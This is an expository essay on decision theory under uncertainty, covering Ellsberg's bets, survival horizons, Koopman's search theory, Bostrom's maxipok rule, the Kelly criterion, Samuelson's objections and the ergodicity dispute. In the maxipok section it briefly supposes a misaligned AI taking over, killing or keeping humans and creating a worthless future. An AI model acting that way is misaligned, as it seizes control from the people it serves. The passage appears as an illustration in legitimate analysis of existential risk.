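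Under such a limit, the best action depends on how much of the budget is left. Suppose that from a certain rock, a steady route always uses 5 units of energy, while a shortcut uses 3 units with probability 0.6 and 9 units otherwise, for an average of 5.4. With 6 units left, the rover should take the steady route, which is certain to succeed. With 4 units left, the steady route is certain to fail and the shortcut has a 60% chance of success, so the rover should take the shortcut despite its higher average energy use. For the same reason, someone who needs a fixed sum of money may do best to gamble for it.

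### Ellsberg's bets

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described bets that people disagree about even though each has only two outcomes. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, all red or black, in unknown proportions. You choose an urn and a colour, draw a ball from that urn, and win $100 if the ball is that colour. Many people don't mind which colour they choose but would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture. Others don't mind which urn they use.

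Someone who strictly prefers the known urn, whether betting on red or on black, cannot be maximising a probability of winning. She would have to think that red and black each have a probability below one half in the unknown urn, but every ball is one or the other, so the two probabilities must sum to one. A risk function doesn't remove the contradiction, because r(q) is lower than r(0.5) only if q is below 0.5.

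Some theories allow for her preference by giving up ordinary probabilities. Buchak mentions Choquet expected utility, in which the weights on events need not sum to one. If the agent gives red and black a weight of 0.4 each in the unknown urn, a bet on either colour is worth less than a bet on the known urn. Another approach is to judge each bet by the lowest probability of winning that she can't rule out.

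The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that she can remove the uncertainty by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to name. Her chance of winning is then exactly one half, whatever the unknown urn contains. This is a good reason not to pay extra for the known urn, but it works only because she can bet on either colour from the same urn. A patient can't do this when choosing between a drug that cures half of those who take it and a single untested drug. If she thinks the new drug has a 55% chance of curing her, she should take it. If she thinks the chance could be anywhere from 30% to 80% and judges by the worst case, she should take the old one.

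"Maximise the probability of success" therefore fully specifies what an agent should do only if she assigns a single probability of success to each policy. The examples below assume that she does.

### Survival without an end date

A survival objective also needs a time horizon. Suppose someone doesn't age but has a 1% chance of dying each year. Her chance of being alive after n years is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after a century and 0.004% after a thousand years. This tends to zero as n grows, so her probability of living for ever is zero. The same is true of any constant yearly risk, however small.

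She has a chance of living for ever only if the risk falls quickly enough. Suppose her risk of dying in year t is 1/(t + 1)², which is a quarter in the first year, a ninth in the second and a sixteenth in the third. Her chance of surviving the first n years is

(3/4) × (8/9) × (15/16) × … = (n + 2) / (2(n + 1))

which tends to one half. If the risk is 1/(t + 1) instead, it still falls towards zero, but her chance of surviving n years is 1/(n + 1), which also tends to zero. In general, if no year is certain to kill her, her chance of surviving for ever is positive exactly when the yearly risks have a finite sum.

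If every available policy gives a zero probability of living for ever, this objective ranks them all equally. Cutting the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.1% does not improve a policy's ranking, even though it raises average survival from 100 years to 1,000. If a policy with a positive probability does exist, the objective favours it almost regardless of its other effects. A 1% chance of living for ever and a 99% chance of dying tomorrow would rank above a constant risk of one in a million a year.

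One repair is to choose a finite date. Suppose an operation has a 20% chance of killing her immediately but cuts her yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.1% if she survives it. Her chance of being alive in ten years is 79% with the operation and 90% without it. In a hundred years, it is 72% with the operation and 37% without it. The operation is better for any date from year 25 onwards. The objective is still binary, but the chosen date defines success and can therefore determine which policy is best. Nothing after that date counts, so if it is 31 December, she should accept a treatment that slightly raises her chance of reaching it and is certain to kill her on 1 January.

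She can soften this cutoff by making the date random. If the date has a 5% chance of arriving each year, it is 20 years away on average, and she has an 83% chance of being alive when it arrives without the operation and a 78% chance with it. If the average is 50 years, the chances are 66% without it and 76% with it. Maximising her chance of being alive on that date is mathematically the same as maximising a discounted count of the years she survives, but the objective is still binary, because she is either alive then or not.

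Maximising expected lifetime replaces the binary objective with a scalar one. The operation now looks much better, with an average of 800 years against 100. But a gamble with a 10% chance of living exactly 400 years and a 90% chance of immediate death also beats a guaranteed 30 years, because it averages 40. Someone who only wanted to reach year 30 would reject that gamble. Expected lifetime also doesn't always rank policies. If her risk of dying in year t is 1/(t + 1), she is certain to die eventually, but her expected lifetime is infinite. It is still infinite if she first takes a 50% risk of immediate death, so the two policies tie.

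Economists sometimes use overtaking criteria to compare plans with no end date. For survival, one policy overtakes another if there is some year after which it always gives a higher chance of still being alive. The operation overtakes doing nothing in year 25. This criterion keeps the original objective's ranking when policies differ in their chance of living for ever, so a policy with a 50% chance eventually overtakes one with a 40% chance. It can also rank policies when both chances are zero.

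The overtaking criterion can't rank every pair of policies. Suppose policy A carries a 1% risk of death in the first year and a 2% risk in every later odd year, while policy B carries a 2% risk in every even year. The chances of survival under A and B are 99% and 100% after one year, 99% and 98% after two, and 97% and 98% after three. The lead keeps changing forever, so neither policy overtakes the other. The criterion also puts no limit on what the agent should give up in the near future to reduce her later risk. A policy that kills her immediately with probability 99.99%, and otherwise carries a yearly risk of 0.99%, overtakes a constant yearly risk of 1% after about 91,000 years, when her chance of being alive is negligible either way. For most purposes, it is more sensible to maximise the chance of surviving to a finite date, fixed or random, provided that she has a reason for choosing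 that date.

### Several threats that she must all survive

Once she has a date and a probability for each policy, she can work out how to divide her budget. Suppose she wants to live through the year and faces a 20% risk from heart disease and an independent 5% risk from infection. Spending x thousand pounds on her heart cuts the first risk to 0.2e^(−x), and spending y thousand on preventing infection cuts the other to 0.05e^(−y). Her chance of survival is

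S = (1 − 0.2e^(−x)) × (1 − 0.05e^(−y))

Each pound cuts either risk by the same proportion, so the next pound does more good when spent on the larger risk. She should spend only on her heart until that risk has fallen to 5%, the same as the infection risk, which takes £1,386. She should then split any further money equally. If she has £1,000, she should spend it all on her heart, which gives an 88.0% chance of survival, compared with 85.2% for an equal split. If she has £3,000, she should spend £2,190 on her heart and £810 on preventing infection. Both risks then fall to 2.2%, and her chance of survival is 95.6%, compared with 94.5% for an equal split and 94.1% if she spends everything on her heart.

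She needs to consider how quickly spending reduces each threat as well as how large it is, because a smaller threat can be worth spending on sooner if it is cheaper to reduce. If spending on infection worked three times as fast, cutting that risk to 0.05e^(−3y), she should spend about £840 of her £1,000 on her heart and £160 on infection, which would give her an 88.5% chance of survival.

Assuming the threats are independent affects her chance of survival but, in the original example, not the best split. If the two causes of death never occur in the same year, her chance of survival after spending £3,000 is one minus the sum of the risks, or 95.5%. If the smaller risk threatens only people whom the larger one would kill anyway, her chance is one minus the larger risk, or 97.8%. In both cases, her best split still reduces the two risks to the same level.

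A threat that she can't do anything about reduces the value of fighting the others. If there is also an independent 50% chance that a war will kill her, each pound she spends on her heart or on infection adds half as much to her chance of survival. The best split between the two doesn't change, because the risk of war halves the value of both. She might spend less in total if she has other uses for the money, but someone who cares only about survival should still spend it all.

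She also has no reason to favour a threat because it comes first. Suppose she faces a 20% risk this year and another next year, and has £2,000 to reduce them, with the same exponential returns. Money spent on either year's risk is useless to her objective if she dies in the other year. She should spend £1,000 on each, which gives her an 85.8% chance of surviving both. If she instead wanted to maximise the expected number of years she completes, she should spend about £1,350 this year and £650 next year, because surviving this year would count for something even if she died in the next. Her chance of surviving both would fall to 84.9%.

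### When one success is enough

Spreading a budget tends to be better when every part of a plan must work, but concentrating it can be better when only one part must. Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between two independent tasks, and each unit raises the chance of success at one task by ten percentage points, starting from zero. If she needs both tasks to succeed, an equal split gives her a 25% chance, and putting all 10 units into one task gives her no chance. If she needs only one to succeed, an equal split gives her a 75% chance, and putting everything into one task makes success certain.

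Searching for a lost object is a problem of this kind, except that success in one place rules out success in another. The mathematician Bernard Koopman studied it for the US Navy during the Second World War, to help find enemy submarines. His paper *The Theory of Search* (1957) used different methods to rework results from a confidential naval report.

His model needs a formula for how the chance of finding something depends on effort. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives it for a searcher who travels a random path of length L through a region of area A and detects targets across a strip of width W. Engler divides the path into N short segments. Each has a chance of about WL/(NA) of passing close enough to the target, so the chance that they all miss is (1 − WL/(NA))ᴺ. As N grows, this tends to e^(−WL/A), so the chance of finding a target that is in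 the region is 1 − e^(−x), where x = WL/A is the area swept divided by the area of the region. Sweeping an area equal to the whole region gives only a 63% chance, because a random path keeps crossing ground already covered. Engler thinks a random path is a realistic assumption even for planned searches, because of navigational and other errors.

Suppose a lost walker is in a valley with probability 0.7 or on a ridge with probability 0.3. The two are equally large, and the rescuers have enough time to sweep twice the area of either. If they put effort x into the valley and y into the ridge, their chance of finding the walker is

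0.7 × (1 − e^(−x)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−y)), with x + y = 2

After x units of effort in the valley and y on the ridge, further effort raises the chance of success at a rate of 0.7e^(−x) per unit in the valley and 0.3e^(−y) per unit on the ridge. These rates are equal when x exceeds y by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The best split is therefore 1.42 units for the valley and 0.58 for the ridge, which gives a 66.3% chance of success. Equal effort gives 63.2%, and searching only the valley gives 60.5%. If the rescuers had less than 0.85 units in total, they should spend it all in the valley.

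Engler's formulas compare probability per unit of area, so the more likely place isn't always the one to search first. If the valley covers 10 square kilometres and the ridge covers 2, the probability per square kilometre is 0.07 in the valley and 0.15 on the ridge. The rescuers should sweep about 1.5 square kilometres on the ridge before they begin on the valley.

In this model, it makes no difference whether the rescuers divide all their effort at the start or wait to see how the search goes. If the original search, with regions of equal size, fails after 1.42 units in the valley and 0.58 on the ridge, the two places are then equally likely by Bayes' rule. Another unit of effort should be split equally between them, for totals of 1.92 and 1.08. That is also the best way to divide 3 units from the start. Engler reports that Koopman noticed this property in 1946. It means that one plan can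 give the best chance of success at every moment, so the rescuers don't need to know how long they will have. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) says that plans of this kind are the theoretical basis of the US Coast Guard's planning system for search and rescue.

The result depends on the formula for detection. De Guenin's *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961) extends the theory to other formulas, and Engler mentions mining and oil exploration as cases where the exponential formula fails. For example, if a drill has to reach a certain depth before it can find anything, spreading a small budget over many sites may find nothing.

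The best split is also different if the possible successes are independent. Suppose two lines of research could each produce a cure. One has a 70% chance of being workable and the other has a 30% chance, and effort x finds the cure in a workable line with probability 1 − e^(−x). With 2 units of effort, the best split is 1.85 for the likelier line and 0.15 for the other, which gives a 60.7% chance of at least one cure. Putting everything into the likelier line gives 60.5%, and splitting the effort equally gives 54.8%. In the search for the walker, the ridge is worth searching partly because the walker is there whenever the valley is empty. Here, both lines could produce a cure, and the second cure would add nothing to the objective.

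The rescuers' 66.3% chance also depends on their beliefs. Hong distinguishes it from the true detection probability, which depends on where the object is. Under the best plan, the chance of finding the walker is 75.9% if he is in the valley and 43.8% if he is on the ridge. To maximise the true probability, the rescuers would have to put all their effort where he actually is, which requires knowing his location. But Hong proves that the true probability also approaches one as effort increases, provided that the searchers have not ruled out the actual location and that unlimited effort there would be certain to succeed.

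Experts may disagree about the probabilities. Suppose the rescuers have 4 units of effort and trust two experts equally. One expert gives a 95% probability that the walker is in the valley, and the other gives 50%. If the rescuers average the probabilities, they get 72.5%, and the best plan puts 2.48 units into the valley. If they instead work out the best plan for each expert and average the plans, they put 2.74 units there. Hong shows that averaging plans can give a higher true chance of detection. Here it does if the walker is in the valley (93.5% against 91.7%), but it gives a lower chance if he is on the ridge (71.7% against 78.0%). Hong's examples therefore don't show that averaging plans is the better policy for someone who doesn't know where to look, and under the averaged probabilities it is slightly worse.

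### What counts as the survivor

An agent who wants to survive also has to decide what must still exist at the end. A permanent coma counts as success for a person who wants her body to stay alive, but not for one who wants her conscious life to continue. A firm may survive as a legal entity after selling its business and dismissing its staff, or its business may continue under a new owner after the legal entity has dissolved. A family line survives if any descendant does, so a parent who cares only about the line may have reason to die for a child.

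Counting copies or descendants as survival can change how an agent should spend its budget. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of being destroyed. It can either strengthen itself, cutting that risk to 5%, or make a perfect copy that faces its own independent risk of 20%. If the survival of either is enough, making the copy gives a 96% chance of success, and strengthening gives 95%. If only the original counts, making the copy gives 80%, and strengthening still gives 95%. The decision therefore depends on whether the agent regards a copy as itself. Philosophers dispute that question in the case of persons, and calculating probabilities cannot settle it.

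Copies are also less useful if the same event could destroy them all, as when every member of a lineage lives in one valley. If half of the 20% risk came from an event that would destroy both copies, and the other half from separate accidents to each, the chance that at least one survives would be about 89%, and strengthening would be better.

### Bostrom's maxipok rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a binary objective to humanity's future. His maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophes include the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and any permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that human survival is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding such a catastrophe. For example, a misaligned AI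 might take over and create a nearly worthless future, but preserve some humans as we preserve giant pandas.

Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb for people who want to do good impartially. Forethought, a research organisation, objects that acceptable futures can differ greatly in value. In its main example, terrorists will soon be able to make weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but would make civilisation more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently reducing its value by 5%. Someone following maxipok would create the government. If extinction has value 0 and survival without the government has value 100, creating it lowers the expected value from 99 to 95.

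Forethought separates the effect of an action on the chance of catastrophe from its effect on the value of the future if there is no catastrophe:

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Here P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if catastrophe is avoided, x is the action, and b is the baseline of doing nothing useful. For the world government, the first term is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Under maxipok, only the change from P_b to Pₓ counts.

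Ignoring the second term would do little harm if almost all futures were either nearly worthless or about equally good, whatever anyone did. Forethought calls this claim Dichotomy. One of the arguments it considers for the claim is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually become close to ideal. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally right and not care, or might avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind.

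Another argument is that value has an upper limit, and most surviving civilisations would come close to it. But the limit would have to be low enough for most of them to reach and still far above the value of the world today. Forethought also argues that there is no similar limit on how bad things can get. Some futures in which civilisation survives could then range from neutral to terrible, and making the terrible ones less bad would be worth a great deal.

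Dichotomy might also follow if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than nearly any other likely use, since only futures devoted to it would have much value. Forethought is undecided whether this is true, but replies that different groups may control different shares of the resources. If a group that put its share to the best use controlled 30% of them, the future would have about 30% of its possible value, and raising that share to 31% would improve the future without changing the chance of survival. This reply works best if there are only a few groups. With a vast number, the total share put to the best use might be hard for anyone now to change, and the main question would again be whether civilisation survives long enough for the resources to be divided.

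Another defence of maxipok is that only catastrophes have lasting effects. Forethought answers that if only extinction lasts, the right aim is the survival of any civilisation of human origin. This differs from maxipok, because an AI takeover that killed every human could still leave such a civilisation behind. Forethought also thinks that the permanent entrenchment of some values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction. For example, AI systems might enforce a constitution indefinitely, or the first groups to settle other star systems might be able to hold them for ever.

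These arguments are stronger against maxipok as a general principle than as a rule of thumb. Forethought tests a precise version, which says that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at reducing existential risk. One counterexample can refute that claim, but a rule of thumb that sometimes gives bad results can still be worth using if the alternatives do worse in practice. People who disagree about which future would be best may still agree to avoid extinction, and many of the worst ways to entrench bad institutions would count as existential catastrophes anyway.

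Whether maxipok leads to the right choice also depends on the size of the risk. In the world government example, giving up 5% of the future's value to remove a 1% risk of extinction is not worthwhile, but it would be if the risk were above 5%. At a risk of 20%, creating the government would raise the expected value from 80 to 95, so someone following maxipok would choose correctly.

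## Scalar objectives such as wealth under uncertainty

Suppose someone with £10,000 can bet on 20 tosses of a coin that she knows lands heads 60% of the time. Before each toss she chooses how much to stake on heads, and she wins or loses that amount. Her only aim is to have as much money as possible at the end, but this doesn't determine how much she should stake.

If she stakes everything on every toss, her expected final wealth is 1.2²⁰ times her starting wealth, or about £383,000. But she avoids ruin only if all 20 tosses land heads, which has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or 0.004%, and would leave her with about £10.5 billion. If she stakes 20% of her current money each time, she can never lose all of it. Her expected final wealth is then 1.04²⁰ = 2.19 times her starting wealth, or £21,900. The most likely result is 12 heads and 8 tails, which leaves her with 1.2¹² × 0.8⁸ = 1.50 times her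 starting wealth, or about £15,000.

### What wanting more money settles

Stochastic dominance, which ranked chances of survival above, also applies to amounts of money. If A and B are the final amounts under two policies, A first-order stochastically dominates B when

P(A ≥ w) ≥ P(B ≥ w) for every amount w, and P(A ≥ w) > P(B ≥ w) for at least one w

For example, betting £2,000 on heads dominates betting £2,000 on tails. Either bet leaves her with at least £8,000, but the bet on heads has a 60% chance of leaving her with £12,000, against 40% for tails. The bet on heads dominates even though the bet on tails does better whenever the coin lands tails, because dominance depends only on the probability of each amount.

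If expected utilities are finite, A dominates B exactly when every utility function that rises with wealth gives A the higher expected utility. Dominance therefore covers the comparisons that everyone who wants more money can agree on, whatever their attitude to risk.

It doesn't determine how much she should stake. A larger stake on a single toss leaves her with more after heads and less after tails, so no stake dominates any other. Neither of the two policies for 20 tosses dominates the other either. Staking 20% is far more likely to leave her with at least £15,000, but only staking everything gives her any chance of more than £383,000, which is what staking 20% would leave her with after 20 heads in a row.

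### Four ways to complete the objective

"As much money as possible" could mean the highest expected wealth, the highest median wealth, the fastest long-run growth or the highest expected utility. The table compares five policies on the first three measures and on the chance of making a profit. Under each policy, she stakes a fixed fraction of her current money on every toss.

| Stake | Expected final wealth | Median final wealth | Long-run growth per toss | Chance of ending above £10,000 |
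|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £10,000 | £10,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | £14,900 | £13,500 | 1.5% | 76% |
| 20% | £21,900 | £15,000 | 2.0% | 60% |
| 40% | £46,600 | £9,500 | −0.2% | 42% |
| 100% | £383,000 | £0 | −100% | 0.004% |

Each pound she stakes gains 20p on average, so maximising expected wealth means staking everything every time.

She has at least an even chance of ending with the median amount or more, and at least an even chance of ending with that amount or less. Staking 20% has the highest median of all policies that stake a fixed fraction. But the median doesn't depend on how bad the worse half of the results are. Judged by the median, a 51% chance of £15,100, with nothing otherwise, is better than a certain £15,000.

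The long-run growth rate describes what would happen if the tosses never stopped. If Wₙ is her wealth after n tosses, it is

g = lim (1/n) ln(Wₙ / W₀) as n → ∞

If she stakes 20% of her wealth on each toss, it grows in the long run by a factor of 1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 = 1.020 per toss. If she stakes 40%, it slowly shrinks in the long run, even though every bet is in her favour and her expected wealth rises by 8% per toss. A one-off gain, such as a gift of £1,000 before the first toss, doesn't change the long-run growth rate, though it gives her a better chance of reaching many levels of wealth.

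Expected utility gives her a definite answer only once she has decided how much each further pound is worth to her. If her utility equals her wealth, w, she should stake everything. The best stake is 38% if her utility is the square root of w, 20% if it is the logarithm of w, and 10% if it is −1/w. All four functions rise with wealth, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions permit any of them.

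*A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* applies another measure to this same bet, the average logarithmic growth divided by its standard deviation. By that measure she shouldn't bet at all, because growth rises more slowly than volatility as the stake increases.

### The Kelly criterion

The stake of 20% comes from a formula by John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings the results of baseball games while bets are still open, but is sometimes wrong. A wire that is right 60% of the time puts the gambler in the same position as the woman with the coin.

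If the gambler stakes a fraction f of his money each time, every win multiplies it by 1 + f and every loss by 1 − f. Over a long run, about 60% of his bets win, so the growth rate is

G(f) = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

This is highest where its slope is zero:

0.6 / (1 + f) = 0.4 / (1 − f), so 0.6 − 0.6f = 0.4 + 0.4f, and f = 0.2

For any bet at even odds, the best fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, as long as this is positive.

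Kelly's main interest was communication. With logarithms to base two, the highest growth rate for this bet is 0.029 per toss, which equals the number of bits of information the wire transmits per toss, as Claude Shannon defined it. At that rate, the gambler's money doubles about every 34 tosses in the long run.

Kelly noted that a gambler who stakes everything on each bet maximises his expected wealth, but will go broke with probability one if he keeps playing. A gambler who uses Kelly's formula will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who stakes any other fixed fraction of his wealth, and stay ahead. Kelly conceded that if play stops after a set number of bets, whether to stake everything depends on how the gambler values a fortune relative to being broke.

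He also said that he used the logarithm because the logarithms of successive gains add up, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and not because it described how much the gambler valued money. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, the gains themselves would add up, and he should bet the whole dollar each week on whatever had the highest expected return.

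Kelly had compared his gambler only with others who always divide their money in the same way. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), the statistician Leo Breiman extended the comparison to policies that change with time or with past results. He proved that any given policy has zero probability of ending up infinitely far ahead of Kelly's. The outcome depends on how far the other policy's expected logarithmic growth falls short of Kelly's, added up over all tosses. If this total is infinite and the policy never risks everything, the Kelly gambler's wealth almost surely becomes an unlimited multiple of the other gambler's. If the total is finite, the Kelly gambler's wealth stays within some finite multiple of the other's. For example, if the Kelly stake is 20%, someone who stakes 10% for the first hundred tosses and 20% after that has a finite total shortfall, but someone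 who always stakes 10% does not.

Breiman also studied how long it takes to reach a target wealth. Under a mild technical condition, no policy has a shorter expected time than Kelly's in the limit of large targets. Another policy may reach a particular target sooner on average, but never by more than a fixed number of tosses, which is the same for all policies and targets.

These results describe the long run, which can take many tosses to reach. After 20 tosses, someone who stakes 20% has only a 60% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 10%. The chance is about 70% after 100 tosses and 94% after 1,000.

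*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) lists maximising the median among the good properties of Kelly's policy. That is true here if she must stake the same fraction every time, but she can achieve a much higher median if she can vary the fraction. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses, and the 197,000 or so with the most heads have a combined probability of just over 50%. At even odds, she can arrange her stakes so that all her money ends up on those sequences. This multiplies her money by 1,048,576/197,000, or about 5.3, if one of them occurs, and leaves her with nothing otherwise. Her median is then £53,000 instead of £15,000, but she has almost an even chance of ruin.

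### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson agreed that, over a long enough period, a Kelly investor is virtually certain to end up richer than someone who follows a different fixed policy, but he denied that this showed how people should invest (Samuelson 1971, *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*). Kelly's policy may still have lower expected utility than the other policy, and may not even come close to the best, because the rare cases in which it does worse may matter more than the common cases in which it does better.

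For someone whose utility is −1/w, this makes a large difference to the bet on the coin. With a stake of 20%, a win divides 1/w by 1.2 and a loss divides it by 0.8. On average, each toss therefore multiplies 1/w by

0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

Her expected utility never changes, so the plan is exactly as good for her as never betting, even though after a million tosses she would almost certainly be enormously rich. Further wealth adds little to her utility once she is rich, and the small chance of losing nearly everything cancels that gain. A stake of 10% is best for her however many tosses remain. For someone whose utility is the square root of wealth, Kelly's policy is too cautious, also regardless of the number of tosses.

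In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson had objected to a related appeal to large numbers. He offered a colleague a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that this is inconsistent if the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. The colleague would then refuse the hundredth bet whatever had happened before it. Knowing this, he should treat the ninety-ninth as the last and refuse that too, and so on back to the first.

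The theorem's condition is demanding, because someone may refuse a bet at their present wealth but accept it when richer. Ross (1999) showed that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common within it. This answers the claim that only a muddled person would accept the series, but it doesn't show that everyone should accept it, let alone stake Kelly's fraction.

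Ziemba, who used Kelly's methods in investment and betting, agrees with Samuelson's points. He reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% on the stake. The chance of winning ranged from 57% at even odds to 19% at five to one. An investor who started with $1,000 and staked Kelly's fraction ended with a median of $17,269, and the money grew more than a hundredfold in 166 runs. But 130 runs failed to make a profit, and the worst ended with $18. Staking half as much gave a median of $8,043 and a worst result of $145. With that smaller stake, 46 runs failed to make a profit and only one grew more than a hundredfold.

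Defenders of Kelly's policy can reply that they want growth for its own sake, not as a means to expected utility. Ziemba takes a precise form of this reply from David Luenberger, who considered investors with preferences over infinite sequences of wealth. If such an investor is indifferent to changes in any finite number of terms, then under Luenberger's assumptions only the mean and variance of logarithmic growth can matter to her, and in the simplest case only the mean. Robert Merton and Samuelson had objected that criteria of this kind are not expected utilities. Ziemba accepts this and treats long-run growth as a separate criterion.

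The reply is coherent as a statement of what someone might want. But the woman with 20 tosses wants to be rich after the last one, and an investor who disregards any finite number of dates disregards that date too. Harry Markowitz defended saying that the faster-growing portfolio does better "in the long run", but granted that an investor with a finite life needn't choose it. Samuelson was blunter in Institutional Investor's *The Backward Art of Investing Money*, written when he was 89. He said that only people with logarithmic utility should maximise growth, and called seeking the best chance of the largest winnings "a stupid desideratum".

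Staking less than Kelly's fraction is a common compromise. In the 20-toss bet, staking half of it keeps about three quarters of the long-run growth. Even if growth is all she wants, a smaller stake also protects her from betting far too much when she overestimates the coin's bias in her favour.

### The ergodicity dispute

The physicist Ole Peters has argued that the logarithm need not express a personal taste for caution. His argument borrows from physics the idea of an ergodic quantity, one whose average over a long time equals its expected value at a single time. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) describes a fair coin that adds 50% to a person's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. Expected wealth rises by 5% a toss, but one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so someone who keeps playing loses about 5% a toss in the long run.

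Peters claims that economics made a mistake by replacing wealth with its expected value before working out how fast wealth grows, and then attributed people's reluctance to take such bets to their psychology. He proposes finding a function of wealth that changes at a steady average rate under the conditions the person faces, and choosing the option that makes it grow fastest. The function is wealth itself if bets add or subtract fixed sums, and the logarithm of wealth if they multiply it. The same person may therefore look bold in one setting and timid in the other. Kelly's advice about the weekly dollar depends on the same distinction.

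Peters also objects that an expected value averages over copies of the person in parallel worlds, whose winnings she can't share. Suppose instead that a million people each bet everything they have on each of 20 tosses of their own 60% coin. About 37 of them would end with a million times their starting wealth and the rest with nothing. If they had agreed to pool their winnings, each would receive about 38 times what they began with. Expected wealth is a good guide for a member of that pool, but someone playing alone will typically end with nothing.

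Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang answered Peters in the same journal in 2020. According to Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020), they attribute his case to elementary misunderstandings. Expected utility theory doesn't need to assume ergodicity, because it represents how a person ranks lotteries, including lotteries that may happen only once and so have no time average. It doesn't predict what the person will receive or require her to interact with copies of herself in parallel worlds.

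The two approaches also overlap more than Peters's criticism suggests. His earlier paper, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, says that its solution is mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's use of logarithmic utility. Peters also shows how to match each growth rate with a utility function. For someone who reinvests her winnings and has logarithmic utility, the same stake is best under both approaches. If someone else would rather stake 10%, expected utility theory allows her to value money in a way that makes 10% best, whereas Peters would look for the explanation in her circumstances.

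Exploring Economics' *The ergodicity problem in economics* reports that later critics have called the approach unoriginal or too simple, and regards its merits as unsettled. The charge of unoriginality is fair for the advice, since Kelly had recommended the same stakes in 1956 and Henry Latané had argued for maximising growth in 1959. Peters clearly explains why expected wealth can mislead someone who reinvests. But he doesn't answer Samuelson, because a person may understand exactly how fast her money would grow and still prefer a safer policy for her 20 tosses.

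### Two betting experiments

Peters's account, unlike a fixed utility function, predicts that people should become more cautious when bets multiply their wealth than when bets add to it. Meder, Rabe and colleagues in Copenhagen tested this in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021). They recruited 20 people and analysed the choices of 18, excluding one who fell asleep and another who failed to learn the task.

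Participants came on two days and received 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, each day. They first watched how images changed their balance. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum, and on the other it multiplied the balance by a fixed factor, from about a half to about two. They then made 312 choices between pairs of images, knowing that each image in the chosen pair had an even chance of taking effect. They didn't see the result after each choice. At the end of the day, the experimenters picked ten of the chosen pairs at random and applied the results to the balance.

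The researchers fitted a utility function with one risk-aversion parameter, where 0 means utility is linear in wealth and 1 means it is logarithmic. The most likely values were 0.15 for the additive day and 1.15 for the multiplicative day. The shift was very close to the 1.0 that Peters's theory predicts.

A simpler test used only the 25 of the 312 choices in which linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles. Participants chose the gamble that logarithmic utility favoured 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% of the time on the additive day, so they showed no clear preference on the additive day for the gambles that linear utility favoured.

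The design also allows another explanation. Each day had nine images, with effects equally spaced in kroner on the additive day and in logarithms on the multiplicative day. If a participant remembered the images in order from worst to best and chose the pair with the better average rank, her choices would look linear on the additive day and logarithmic on the multiplicative day, even if she had never thought about growth. Spacing the images differently could separate the two explanations. With 18 participants, the experiment is good evidence that the setting affected their choices, but weaker evidence that they were maximising growth.

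In *Rational Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2016), Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey ran an experiment with almost exactly the bet that opened this discussion. They gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin that the participants knew had a 60% chance of landing heads. Most were students of finance and economics or young finance professionals. They could keep their winnings, up to $250.

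In Haghani and Dewey's coin-betting experiment, about 28% of participants lost everything, and only 21% reached the maximum payout. Haghani and Dewey estimated that about 95% would have reached it by staking a constant 10% to 20% of their money on each toss. Nearly a third of participants staked everything on a single toss at some point, and about two thirds bet on tails at least once.

These mistakes differ in kind. Staking everything can be right for someone who wants the highest expected wealth, at least while she is far below the maximum. Betting on tails is wrong on every account of what it means to want more money, including Kelly's and Samuelson's, because the same bet on heads dominates it. Some participants, though, may have bet on tails for fun or because they doubted what they had been told about the coin.

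### The St Petersburg game

Expected wealth runs into a further difficulty if there is no limit to how much someone can win. In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, described what we now call the St Petersburg game. In the version that *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* describes, a fair coin is tossed until it lands tails. If the first tail comes on toss n, the player receives 2ⁿ, which we can take to be in pounds. The expected payment is

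(1/2) × 2 + (1/4) × 4 + (1/8) × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. Someone who maximises expected wealth should therefore give up any finite sum to play, even though she has a 75% chance of receiving £4 or less.

Nobody could pay the largest prizes. If the bank has only £1,048,576, which is the prize for reaching the twentieth toss, the game pays just £21 on average. Limiting the bank's funds makes the expected prize finite in this game, but it doesn't show that someone who maximises expected wealth would value an unlimited game sensibly.

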